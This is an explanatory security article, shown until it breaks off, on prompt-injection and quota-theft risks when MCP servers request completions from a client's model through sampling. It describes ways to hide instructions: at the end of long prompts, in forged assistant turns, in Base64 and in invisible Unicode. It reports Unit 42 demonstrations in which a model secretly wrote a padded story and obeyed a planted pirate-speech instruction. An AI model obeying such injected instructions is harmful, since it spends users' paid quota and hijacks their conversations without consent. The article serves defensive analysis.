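# Security risks of letting MCP servers request completions from a client's model

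## How a server gets a completion from the user's model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. In ordinary use the traffic has one direction: the application calls an outside program and the program answers. Sampling reverses this. The outside program sends a prompt to the application, the application runs the prompt on the user's own model, and the program gets the resulting text, called a completion. (The name comes from machine learning, where producing text from a model means drawing a sample from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.)

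Sampling creates a security problem because it lets someone the user may never have heard of write input for the user's model. The user pays for the completion, and the output can end up in the user's conversation. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026, but it still works. The earliest revision that can remove it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

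### Host, client and server

The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant. It holds the conversation and has access to the model. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. A server is an outside program that offers tools and data to the host over MCP. It can run on the user's machine or on the internet.

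The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns security decisions to the host, which controls which connections exist, enforces consent and coordinates sampling. The host keeps the full conversation history, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. MCP's documents often use "client" where the host makes the decision. For example, in the architecture's message diagram, the client forwards a sampling request to the host, and the host returns the model's answer. "Client-side" therefore means done in either the client or the host.

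Sampling exists mainly because models cost money. A developer whose server needs a language model could open an account with a model provider, store an API key (the secret credential the provider uses for billing) and pay for every user's requests. Sampling makes this unnecessary, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* presents the absence of server API keys as an advantage. The editor Visual Studio Code added the feature in June 2025. *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025), which announced the addition, called sampling perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability and explained that servers could now use the user's existing model subscription. The editor lets the user choose from a list which models each server may use.

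Servers can have legitimate reasons to request completions. The Model Context Protocol's *client concepts* guide (2025) describes a travel server that collects 47 flight options from airlines and needs to weigh a cheap overnight flight against a convenient morning one. That judgement is awkward to write as ordinary code but easy for a language model. The server sends the list and the user's preferences in a sampling request, then uses the completion to present three recommendations.

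### One request, step by step

A simpler case comes from Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks: a server with a tool called `summarize_file`. Without sampling, the server would have to run some summarising algorithm of its own. With sampling, and under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, the sequence goes like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise a file. The host's model picks the `summarize_file` tool, and the client sends the tool call to the server.
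2. The server reads the file. It then writes a prompt that asks for a summary in three key points and puts the file's text with it.
3. The server answers the tool call with a notice that it needs more input. Inside this notice is the sampling request, a message of the type `sampling/createMessage`.
4. The host may show the request to the user, who can approve it, edit it or refuse it.
5. The host runs the prompt on the model, which produces a completion.
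6. The host may show the completion to the user before it leaves. The client then repeats the original tool call, this time with the completion attached.
7. The server does what it likes with the completion and returns a tool result. The tool result enters the conversation, where the host's model reads it and writes its answer to the user.

Steps 3 and 6 are new. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the server sent its request as a separate message and the client replied to it directly. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces that exchange, changing how the messages travel but not the roles. If the user refuses at step 4, the client can stop, because the server is no longer waiting for a reply.

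The model takes part in two separate exchanges. The host conversation, which is the chat between the user and the assistant, covers steps 1 and 7. The sampling call happens at step 5, and the official guide describes such calls as "processed as separate model calls". During that call, the model by default sees only what the server put into the request, not the chat. The completion goes to the server rather than to the chat.

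The host conversation and the sampling call are separate, but the server can carry content between them in both directions. The server passed the user's file from the conversation into the sampling call. The completion reaches the chat only if the server copies it into the tool result, and nothing requires the server to copy it accurately or to leave anything out. The user sees a question and a summary, but the host may not have displayed the exchange in between. All the attacks on sampling depend on what happens in that exchange or what leaves it.

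### What the request contains, and who controls it

The server writes the prompt and the client chooses the model. They share control of the other fields, and the specification gives the client a good deal of freedom over them.

| Field | What the server puts in it | What the client can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt: a list of messages, each with the role "user" or "assistant" and some text, image or audio | Show it to the user, who can edit or refuse it |
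| `systemPrompt` | An optional overall instruction, for instance that the model should act as a code reviewer | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `maxTokens` | The maximum length of the completion in tokens (words or pieces of words); required | MUST respect it |
| `modelPreferences` | Weights from 0 to 1 for low cost, speed and intelligence, and hints that name preferred models | Makes the final choice of model; SHOULD respect the hints |
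| `includeContext` | A request to add context from this server or from all connected servers | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `tools` | Tools the model may call during this request | Receives such requests only if it has declared support for them |
| `temperature`, `stopSequences`, `metadata` | Finer settings for how the model generates text | MAY change or ignore them |

The server writes both the "user" and the "assistant" messages in a sampling request's `messages` list, whereas in the host conversation they come from the user and the model. A message labeled "user" may therefore contain nothing the user typed, and the "assistant" label is no evidence that a model produced the text. Unit 42 describe the list as the complete conversation history, meaning the history of the sampling exchange as the server supplies it. The host keeps the user's chat separately.

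The Model Context Protocol specification makes model hints non-binding because the host may not have access to the model that the server's developer had in mind. In the specification's example, a host without Claude models maps a hint for one of them to a Gemini model of similar ability. The server also sets the maximum length of the completion in `maxTokens`. The specification puts no ceiling on this number, so any ceiling has to come from the host.

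The client sends the server the completion, the name of the model that produced it and, if known, the reason the model stopped. So even a harmless request lets the server's operator learn which model the user has.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give or want. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to application developers' habit of joining their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treating the output as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In the post's example, a candidate applies to a recruiter whose system scores CVs, and hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker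 has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes.

The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, so programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. Developers can train a language model to give some parts of the text more weight, and they can mark which parts are data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

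OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. But recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Sampling gives an attacker an easier task than the job candidate had. The candidate had to get the model to act on an instruction inside a document that the recruiter's prompt presented as data. A hostile server writes the whole prompt, including the parts labelled as coming from the user, and can also propose the system prompt. Its request still has to get past the host and, if the host asks for approval, the user.

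### The safeguards, and the difference between SHOULD and MUST

The specification recommends reviewing the prompt before it goes to the model (step 4 above) and the completion before it goes to the server (step 6). It says "there **SHOULD** always be a human in the loop" who can deny the request. Applications SHOULD make requests easy to review and let users view and edit the prompt. Clients SHOULD limit the rate of requests, and both sides SHOULD validate message content. The only unconditional MUST in the list of security considerations is that both parties handle sensitive data "appropriately", a word the list does not define.

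*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalized words. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to do otherwise in particular circumstances, provided the developer first understands and weighs the consequences. MAY marks something optional. A host that runs every sampling request without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the specification, if its developers had a reason they considered good enough. So "supports MCP sampling" on a feature list is no evidence that the product asks the user before running a request.

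MCP's own documents are inconsistent about whether users must approve sampling requests. The overview page, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), includes the principle that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", but under a rule on the same page, words like "must" have their binding sense only in capitals. The page also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The official guide to client features describes human control as "not a requirement" and lists automatic approval for trusted operations as an option. The same guide claims that the human-in-the-loop design ensures that server-initiated requests cannot compromise security without the user's explicit consent, but that guarantee depends on a step the guide allows a host to skip.

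The specification lets implementers choose any interface that suits their needs, without further explanation. Under Bradner's rules, a standard should not use MUST to impose a method that programs do not need in order to work together, which plausibly explains this freedom. A server receives the same kind of completion whether the user clicked a button, edited the prompt in a side panel or saw nothing, and no message in the protocol could prove which happened. A dialog that suits a code editor also may not suit a phone app.

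That explains the free choice of interface. It doesn't really explain why approval itself is a SHOULD, because the same rules also permit a MUST to limit potentially harmful behaviour. Both the human-review recommendation and the free choice of interface were already in the first revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, from November 2024. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal that led to the deprecation, says a correct implementation requires human approval, among other things, which is stricter than the specification ever was.

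### The threat model

The threat model that fits sampling comes from Unit 42. In it, the host, client and model all work correctly and nobody has tampered with them, but the server is untrusted. The server may have been malicious when the user installed it, or an attacker may have taken over an honest server later, for example by corrupting a software component it depends on. Unit 42 starts its analysis once the server is connected and leaves out the tricks used to get a user to install a bad server. It also leaves out attacks on the client's infrastructure and programming flaws in the protocol's implementation, such as buffer overflows.

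Even when the host and model work correctly, the host can skip every recommendation marked SHOULD in the MCP specification, and the model can follow an injected instruction. A server that starts behaving maliciously after installation is also a practical concern, because a check at installation would find nothing wrong.

Even without sampling, a hostile server receives whatever the host passes to its tools and writes the tool results that the host's model reads. If it runs on the user's machine, it may also be able to open files there directly. Sampling also lets it use the user's model, on prompts the attacker writes and at the user's expense. A fair assessment of sampling counts only that addition, because a malicious server could still do some harm with sampling switched off.

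## Instructions hidden in a sampling request

A hidden instruction is one that the model reads and the user does not notice. It reaches the model unless a check catches it first. The user may review the request, if the host asks for approval, or the host may run a filter over the text.

Disguising an instruction helps an attacker when the host shows sampling requests to the user or filters them. If the host runs requests without showing them to anyone, an instruction in plain English is already hidden.

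### Where an instruction can hide

The simplest place to hide an instruction is at the end of a long prompt. A request to summarise a source file has to include the file, which can run to hundreds of lines, and a user who wanted a summary has little reason to read to the bottom. Unit 42 used this method in all its demonstrations. Its server sent a normal request for a code summary followed by its own instruction, which was visible to anyone who read that far.

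A server can also hide instructions in earlier turns. Since it writes the turns labelled "assistant", it can compose an exchange in which the model seems to have already agreed to something. A user who looks only at the last message sees a harmless question. Long histories are also normal in sampling requests that involve tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification, the model asks for a tool call, the server runs the tool, and the server then sends a new request containing the original question, the model's tool call and the result. The specification has rules for the form of these histories, such as requiring every tool call to have a result with a matching identifier, but it does not require the client to check that the model made the call. A client could save its earlier replies and compare them with what the server sends back, but its developer would have to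 think of adding this check.

Requests with tools also include the server's description of each tool, which the model reads. The specification recommends that users be able to view "prompts" before sending, but it does not define which fields that covers. If a host displays the messages but leaves out the tool descriptions or the system prompt, the server can put instructions in those fields without the user seeing them.

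A server can hide instructions using an encoding such as Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded text looks like gibberish to a person, but a model can often decode it. A block of Base64 is not suspicious in itself, because MCP uses the same encoding for images and audio in sampling messages.

An attacker can also hide a sentence from the user by spelling it out in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no space on the screen. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models act on such text. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each with a second, wrong answer spelled out invisibly, and counted how often the model gave only the hidden answer. The test used two ways of encoding the text and covered 8,308 outputs.

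Without tools or an explanation of the encoding, no model gave the answer hidden in the invisible text more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. GPT-5.2 gave the hidden answer about 70% of the time with one encoding and almost never with the other, while Claude Opus 4 gave it more often with the latter.

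Graves notes that an attacker who controls only a document cannot supply the explanation, so the high figures don't apply to that case. They come closer to applying to sampling, because a hostile server also writes the prompt around the hidden text and can include the explanation there. But the explanation is visible, so a careful reviewer could spot it unless the host leaves that field out of the display. The decoding tool is also an obstacle, because the server offers and runs the tools in a sampling request. The decoded sentence would therefore go back to the model in a follow-up request, which the host can show. Invisible characters seem to be a real but awkward method for a sampling server, and putting text at the bottom of a long prompt is much easier.

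The host can also hide an instruction or its result by shortening what it shows the user. The copilot that Unit 42 tested summarised the output of MCP tools before displaying it, so the extra text the model had produced never appeared in the chat. A user would have had to expand the raw output in the server's console to find it. An approval dialog that shows only the first lines of a request would hide any instruction further down.

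### Unit 42's test on one coding copilot

Unit 42 built its malicious server from "everything", a demonstration server by Anthropic that exercises all the features of the protocol, including sampling. The researchers added a tool called `code_summarizer`, which took the user's code, sent a fixed prompt to the user's model through sampling and returned a summary. Because the tool did what its name described, the copilot could not distinguish it from a legitimate one when choosing which tool to call.

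The researchers connected this server to a code editor whose copilot supports sampling, then asked the copilot to summarise the main source file of the everything server. They ran this test with three hidden instructions. One made the model write extra text at the user's expense, another changed how the assistant behaved for the rest of the conversation, and the third produced a file the user had not asked for.

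Unit 42's article dates from 2025, according to the reference list in *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a paper that tried to measure attacks of this kind. Unit 42 does not report success rates, how many attempts it made, or whether any failed. It does not name the model, and it withheld the copilot's name, saying that other products could have the same problem. It did not run the server against a second host for comparison.

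The article also does not state whether the copilot asked the user to approve the sampling requests. The fix depends on this detail, because a host that never asks for approval needs a different remedy from one whose users click "allow" without reading.

The test shows that each attack worked at least once, on one product. That product is unlikely to be a freak case, since the server used only documented features of the protocol. But Unit 42 warns that whether the extra text stayed hidden depended on how this copilot presented results, and that other hosts might show the full response or warn the user. A security team can try the three demonstrated attacks on its own host, but the demonstrations don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed there.

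### Maloyan and Namiot's success rates

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios against three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt-injection tests, and wrapped the tools from those tests in MCP servers. The other 137 were new and specific to the protocol, covering sampling and attacks that spread from one server to another. Four of the test servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and a fifth was built to test edge cases in the protocol.

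Sampling attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time, the highest rate of the four attack types. Most of the attack types were also tested without MCP, with the same tools run as direct function calls. Instructions placed in a tool's response, for example, succeeded 28.4% of the time without MCP and 52.1% with it. Sampling has no counterpart outside MCP in this design, so there is no baseline to compare its success rate against.

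| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling attack succeeded | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Sensitive context sent out | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Persisted across sessions | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

A success rate is harder to interpret for sampling than for ordinary prompt injection. In ordinary prompt injection, a hostile instruction conflicts with the user's task, so the rate measures how often the model follows the hostile instruction. In a sampling request, the server sets the task too. A model that writes a summary and then a story because the prompt asked for both has not really been fooled, so a rate near 100% would be unsurprising for harmless additions like that one. For harmful additions, the rate would mostly depend on how often the model refuses. The paper gives no criteria for scoring its sampling attacks, so readers cannot tell whether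 the 67.2% reflects compliance with harmless additions or failure to refuse harmful ones.

The other two rows are even harder to interpret. By default, a sampling call contains only what the server put into it, so the server has nothing new to steal. A theft rate of 42% to 61% presumably means that the test client added more context or that the attack continued through the host conversation, but the paper does not describe either. It also doesn't explain how an instruction survived into a new session, whereas the effect in Unit 42's demonstration lasted for one session.

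### Faults in the paper

The paper's models date from 2024, and their age matters more because the rest of the paper is not solid, at least on sampling.

The paper does not report how many of the 137 new scenarios used sampling, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. If 70 did, and each ran once per model, the margin on each model's rate would be about 11 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the 13-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude may have been the most resilient, as the paper states, but these figures are weak support for that claim. The paper also gives no link to its code.

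The paper's abstract puts the increase in attack success under MCP at 23–41%, but the results range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, so the abstract leaves out the smallest increase. The overall success rate of 52.8% is not the plain average of the four attack types, which would be 57.1%, and the paper does not explain the weighting. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) repeats the 23–41% figure in a survey of earlier work.

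The authors also seem to have misread the protocol. They analyse "v1.0" of the specification, from December 2024. MCP identifies its revisions by date, and *MCP Clients*, an unofficial reference page on modelcontextprotocol.info, lists five, starting with 5 November 2024. None is called 1.0 or dates from December 2024.

The more serious error is that the paper has the server declare support for sampling, when the client does this. The specification requires the declaration from every client that supports sampling, and modelcontextprotocol.info found sampling among the client capabilities in all five revisions. The paper prints a message in which a server lists sampling among its own capabilities, then warns that a server could declare less and start sending sampling requests later. But a server never needs to declare sampling, and a host that doesn't offer it can't run the request, so the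 escalation the paper describes would not work against such a host.

The same confusion may explain the paper's table of hosts. Maloyan and Namiot examined Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9, and reported that none marked text from sampling requests as coming from a server. They treat this as evidence that users cannot tell a server's prompt from their own, and use it to argue for AttestMCP, their proposed protocol extension, which would require origin labels.

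Cursor, however, does not seem to have supported sampling. *MCP Sampling Support*, a feature request on Cursor's user forum that was still online in March 2026, describes the feature as "still missing" from the editor. An October 2026 check of Cursor's documentation by modelcontextprotocol.info found tools, resources, prompts and two other features, but no sampling.

In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, the official list of applications and the features they support, did not list sampling as a feature of Claude Desktop, Continue or Cursor. It did list sampling for several other applications, including the coding agents goose and Amp. Volunteers maintain the list, so it may contain gaps, and it does not cover the exact versions in the paper. A vendor could also have offered sampling for a while and withdrawn it. The simpler explanation is that the three hosts had no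 label for sampling requests because they never ran any. If so, they were not exposed to the attack, although the table is supposed to show that they were.

The paper supports only fairly modest conclusions. The specification lets a server label its own text "user" and does not require a host to show where the text came from, so neither point needs an experiment. The success rates suggest that 2024 models, in a client the researchers had set up for the purpose, followed a hostile server's prompt more often than not. I would be surprised if that were false, since the server writes the entire prompt, but I would give no weight to the decimal places or the ranking of the models. The table of hosts should not count as evidence about any real product.

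### Tests on newer models

Maloyan and Namiot's figures appear to be the only published success rates for sampling attacks, and there seem to be none for 2026 models. The main newer measurement of MCP attacks, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models with 25 types of attack, none of which uses a sampling request. An earlier benchmark, *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), does not include sampling among its representative server-side and host-side attacks either.

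Two of the attacks in *COPEX* are similar enough to hiding instructions in a sampling request to be informative. One puts the hostile instruction in a file that the model reads, and the other puts it in a tool's response. Each figure for a single attack comes from 15 runs, so 0% means that the attack failed in all 15.

| Model | Instruction in a file | Instruction in a tool response | Average of all 25 attacks |
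|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 20% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 20% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 46.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 93.3% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 81.6% |

The wide variation between models rules out any general claim that newer models have solved the problem or that all models are equally exposed. A second model, not a person, judged whether these two attacks had succeeded. When Birhan and colleagues had a different model rejudge all the attacks scored this way, the two judges agreed in 84.2% of cases, so small differences in the table mean little.

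The zeros are not evidence that a model would resist a hostile sampling request. In these tests the model had a task from a user and could recognise that the text in the file conflicted with it. A sampling request need not contain any such conflict. Graves's results point the same way for two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, which followed invisible text less often when it openly told them to disregard their earlier instructions. A server that writes the whole prompt has no earlier instructions to override, so it can leave out the wording that apparently made those two models less likely to comply.

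These rates also apply only once an attack has reached the model. Birhan and colleagues note that real-world risk also depends on how common attacks are, what access the attacker has and what the attack costs. To attack through sampling, the attacker needs a user to install the server and a host that supports the feature. Getting a user to install it may not be hard. Of the 127 installation guides for MCP servers that Maloyan and Namiot surveyed, 73% told readers to run code directly from GitHub without checking it for tampering. Many products don't support sampling, however, including, it seems, all three in the paper's own table.

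## Unwanted use of the user's model quota

Quota theft is using someone's paid or limited model capacity for work they did not request. An MCP server can do this through sampling without stealing a password or API key, because the host runs the server's prompts on the user's account.

### The summary with a story attached

In Unit 42's first demonstration, the instruction at the end of the summary request asked for a fictional story. The model wrote both the summary and the story. The copilot's condensed display showed only the summary, but the server's log contained the full story. Unit 42 estimated that this added about 1,000 words of output, charged to the user's API credits. The article doesn't report the number of tokens or the amount charged.

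Other hosts may display more, but this would give the user only limited protection. The server in the demonstration appears to have returned the story in its tool result, so a host that displayed tool results in full would have revealed the story. An attacker could instead keep the story and return only the summary. The user could then notice only by seeing the completion before it went to the server, or by seeing how many tokens it used.

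### Larger versions of the theft

Padding a reply is the only form of quota theft through sampling that anyone seems to have demonstrated. Two larger forms rest on argument.

A server could send many sampling requests while it handles a single tool call. This is normal under the protocol when a sampling request involves tools, because the server sends the growing history back after each tool the model uses. The July 2026 specification lets the server repeat this "as many times as needed" and notes that the server might cap the number of rounds, but that offers no protection when the server is the attacker. A server can also ask for several completions at once. The Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers says that one answer to a tool call can hold a set of named requests. There is little doubt that a server can try this, but nobody has published how many rounds real hosts allow.

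The operator of a popular server could also use its customers' models to run unrelated work for free. Unit 42 mentions "external workloads" as a use for stolen quota but did not test one. Pydantic's *MCP Sampling* documents a Python class, intended for legitimate use, that lets a server use the client's model wherever its code would otherwise call a model provider. A dishonest operator could send any job through the same class.

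The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes it harder for a server's operator to exploit users' model quotas. The protocol no longer supports requests that a server starts by itself, so the operator has to wait until a user's assistant calls one of the server's tools, and cannot run jobs overnight while the user is away.

### What the theft costs

The cost depends on how the host's vendor charges. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that supports sampling, used to charge by the number of requests, so a padded reply cost no more than a plain one. On 1 June 2026 Copilot switched to charging for input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed rate (GitHub, 2026), so padding now costs the user money. Some subscribers with annual plans remain on the old scheme.

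Copilot's runtime executes the model call for a sampling request, so the user presumably pays for it like any other call. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* does not list sampling as a billed feature, but its list only gives examples of features that use AI models.

A thousand English words come to about 1,300 tokens, which gives the cost of one padded reply. For the loop, suppose the server makes 20 model calls. The first request contains 2,000 input tokens. Each later request resends everything so far and adds 1,500 tokens, made up of the model's last tool call and the tool's result. The total input is:

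20 × 2,000 + (0 + 1 + … + 19) × 1,500 = 40,000 + 190 × 1,500 = 325,000 tokens

The last request is 30,500 tokens long, but the user pays for more than ten times that many because each request resends the history. The table uses the late-2026 rates from GitHub's *How model pricing works*.

| Model | Padded reply (1,300 output tokens) | 20-call loop, input only | Same loop with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
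| GPT-6 Astra | $0.065 | $3.25 | $0.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.052 | $2.60 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.013 | $0.65 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0007 | $0.03 | $0.007 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same rates for that model, so a user who pays Anthropic directly would lose the same amounts.

The last column assumes that the host caches the repeated history, which makes rereading it much cheaper. A server designed only to get work done has no reason to bypass the cache, but one designed to run up the bill could do so by changing the opening words in every round, because caches generally match text from the beginning.

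An extra five cents is easy to overlook, but it nearly doubles the price of a typical exchange. The Indiana Office of Technology assumes a typical Copilot chat uses 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, which would cost 5.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. The loop is more serious, because six uncached loops on that model would use up the monthly allowance of Copilot Pro, which costs $10 a month and includes 1,500 credits worth one cent each.

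If a popular server had 10,000 users and each lost one padded reply a day on Claude Fable 5.2, the operator would collect 13 million output tokens a day, worth $520 at list price. Each user would lose about $1.56 a month. This version of the attack probably makes the most business sense and is the least likely to draw complaints.

The choice of model affects the cost more than anything else in the table. Prices differ about a hundredfold between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, and a server can include a hint that favors an expensive one. The client makes the final choice, so a host that sends all sampling requests to a cheap model by default cuts the loss from the loop to about three cents. Servers whose work needs a strong model would then give worse answers.

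### Why `maxTokens` does not limit the bill

`maxTokens` limits only output. If the server set it to 200 in every round of the loop above, the 20 replies would contain at most 4,000 tokens and cost at most $0.16 on Claude Fable 5.2, but the input would still cost $2.60.

A single request can be expensive too. Copilot charges $20 per million input tokens when a request to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens. A server that sends 300,000 tokens and sets `maxTokens` to 1 therefore costs the user $6 for a one-token reply. The host still complies with the specification, which does not limit prompt size or the number of requests.

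### Limits a host can set

The specification recommends rate limits and caps on tool loops but gives no numbers. The numbers below are only examples, with costs based on Claude Fable 5.2 pricing without caching.

The first control is a ceiling on the size of each request and reply. The Model Context Protocol reference for C# developers states that the client can choose to sample fewer tokens than the server requested. With ceilings of 8,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, no request can cost more than 14 cents, but Unit 42's story would still fit, along with a short summary. A ceiling of 500 output tokens would cut off the story, but also a thorough code review. Unit 42 suggest setting token limits by type of operation, which would help, although the host has to work out for itself what type each request really is.

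The input ceiling would stop the example loop after five calls, at 25,000 tokens and $0.20. It would also stop a legitimate server from summarising a long source file. A malicious server can get around the ceiling, since it writes the message history and can drop the old messages and start again.

Pydantic's class sets the output limit to 16,384 tokens by default. A host with a lower ceiling that refuses every request above it would break servers that use this default, even when they need only a one-line answer. If the host instead lowers the limit to its ceiling and runs the request, only replies that would exceed the ceiling are affected. The client reports when a reply hits the limit, so a server can request the rest, and the host therefore also needs to count requests.

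A limit per tool call can do that. The July 2026 revision makes such a limit easier to build, because every sampling request now arrives in the answer to a particular call. The client has to count each request inside an answer and carry the count over when it repeats the call, because each repeat has a new message number. Developers may need to add this themselves. In the Ruby library, for example, once a developer registers a function to handle sampling, the client fulfils the embedded requests and repeats the call automatically, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

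With a limit of five requests per tool call and the ceilings above, a hostile server can cost the user at most 72 cents each time the assistant calls it. Fifty calls in a working day could still cost $36. The request limit also breaks tools that do many small jobs, such as one that writes a description for each of 200 files.

A daily budget for each server closes that gap, but the budget has to be low. A server with a budget of 50 cents a day can spend $15 in a 30-day month, which is the entire Copilot Pro allowance. Limiting a server to a tenth of the allowance would mean a budget of five cents a day, slightly less than the cost of one padded reply. Few useful servers could work within that. Daily budgets make more sense for people with larger plans, or when the user can raise a server's budget on a busy day. The host should set the budget in money, since the same number of tokens can cost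 a hundred times more on another model. It should also cap total spending across all servers, because one operator can publish several.

Copilot offers a budget for the whole account. A user can set extra spending to zero and turn on an option that stops usage at the limit. This prevents charges beyond the plan, but a hostile server can still use up the allowance, leaving the user without the assistant until the next month unless they pay more.

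A cap on loop rounds reduces token use more than proportionally, because resending the history makes total input grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds of the example loop use 87,500 input tokens, or 27% of the total for 20. The cap is most useful in a host that allows many requests per tool call. Twenty separate requests of 2,000 tokens cost $0.32, against $2.60 for the loop, so a host could permit those and still stop a growing history after five rounds. An attacker can avoid the cap by pasting earlier results into a new request as plain text, so that it doesn't look like a continuation, but that request still counts toward the limit per tool call. Agents that search a large codebase or debug a program may legitimately need dozens of rounds, and the cap would stop them before they finish. Asking the user about every request would also interrupt the loop, but the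 user could face 20 or more dialogs.

### Finding out which server used the tokens

Logging the tokens each server uses blocks no requests, so it doesn't disrupt legitimate work, but it lets someone find quota theft and remove the server responsible. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool and model invocation with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also observes that many MCP implementations log little or nothing. Exact parameters can include the user's source code, so a company that only wants to detect quota theft may prefer to store token counts instead.

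The NSA also warns about floods of prompts and recursive tasks that exhaust resources and can be hard to tell from legitimate heavy load. The warning is mainly about attackers overloading servers, but a server's theft of a client's quota can be hard to detect for the same reason. A log would probably expose a 20-call loop in a tool that normally makes one call, but probably not 1,300 extra tokens from a server that uses 50,000 on a normal day. Comparing the length of the completion with the length of the tool result can help. A summariser that receives a 1,700-token completion and returns 400 tokens is worth investigating, although an honest server may also discard text it does not need.

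Copilot users currently have no documented way to see the charge for each server's requests. The `/usage` command in Copilot's command-line program breaks down token use by model (GitHub, 2025). Administrators can see the total credits used by each user and organisation, and GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) describes fixes for consumption that those totals had missed. Neither the command nor the totals would separate a hostile server's tokens from the user's own.

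VS Code has two "harnesses", the software that runs an assistant's session. The older one, Local, logs sampling requests and lets the user restrict which models a server may use. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* states that these controls do not apply to sampling in the newer Copilot harness, and that Local will be removed in February 2027. Unless the Copilot harness gains a similar log before then, users will lose the existing one while sampling is still part of the protocol.

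Developers who build their own application on Copilot's software development kit can assemble a rough log of each MCP server's token use. The kit emits a usage event for every model call in a turn, and GitHub's *Usage and billing* shows how to read the token counts from it. The usage event has no field for an MCP server, according to GitHub's *Streaming events*. The kit emits a separate event for each sampling request, and GitHub's *Record Class SamplingRequestedEvent.SamplingRequestedEventData* lists a field for the server's name but none for a token count. A developer could match the two kinds of event by time, which should work while one server is active but becomes guesswork when several are. The application also has to record the usage events as they occur, because the kit does not save them or replay them when a session resumes.

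## What passes between a sampling call and the host conversation

Quota theft doesn't change the user's chat, but a completion can also do harm inside the chat if the server copies it into a tool result. Legitimate servers also copy completions this way. For example, the MCP documentation for Ruby developers includes a summarising tool that returns the completion unchanged.

In an example from goose's *MCP Sampling Extensions*, a user asks the coding agent goose why a database is slow. The database server collects query times and table sizes, requests a diagnosis from goose's model through sampling, and returns the answer. goose then tells the user which index is missing and gives the command to create it. Sampling is on by default in goose, so any server that uses it can do this. A server, whether honest or hostile, can therefore bring commands into the chat that a model wrote in a call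 the user never saw.

### An instruction that returns as a tool result

Unit 42's second demonstration did so. The malicious server again asked for a code summary, but this time it told the model to include an instruction in its answer. That planted instruction targeted the assistant in the host conversation. The attack works like this:

1. The model writes the summary and includes the planted instruction.
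2. The client sends this completion to the server.
3. The server returns the completion as its tool result.
4. The host keeps the tool result in the conversation and sends the conversation to the model each time the user writes something. The model therefore reads the planted instruction again on every turn, and the server has nothing more to do.

The planted instruction told the assistant to talk like a pirate. The researchers then asked it to suggest improvements to the code without using any tools, and it gave eight suggestions in pirate speech. Since they had ruled out tools, the text already in the conversation was presumably enough to cause the pirate speech, without further input from the server.

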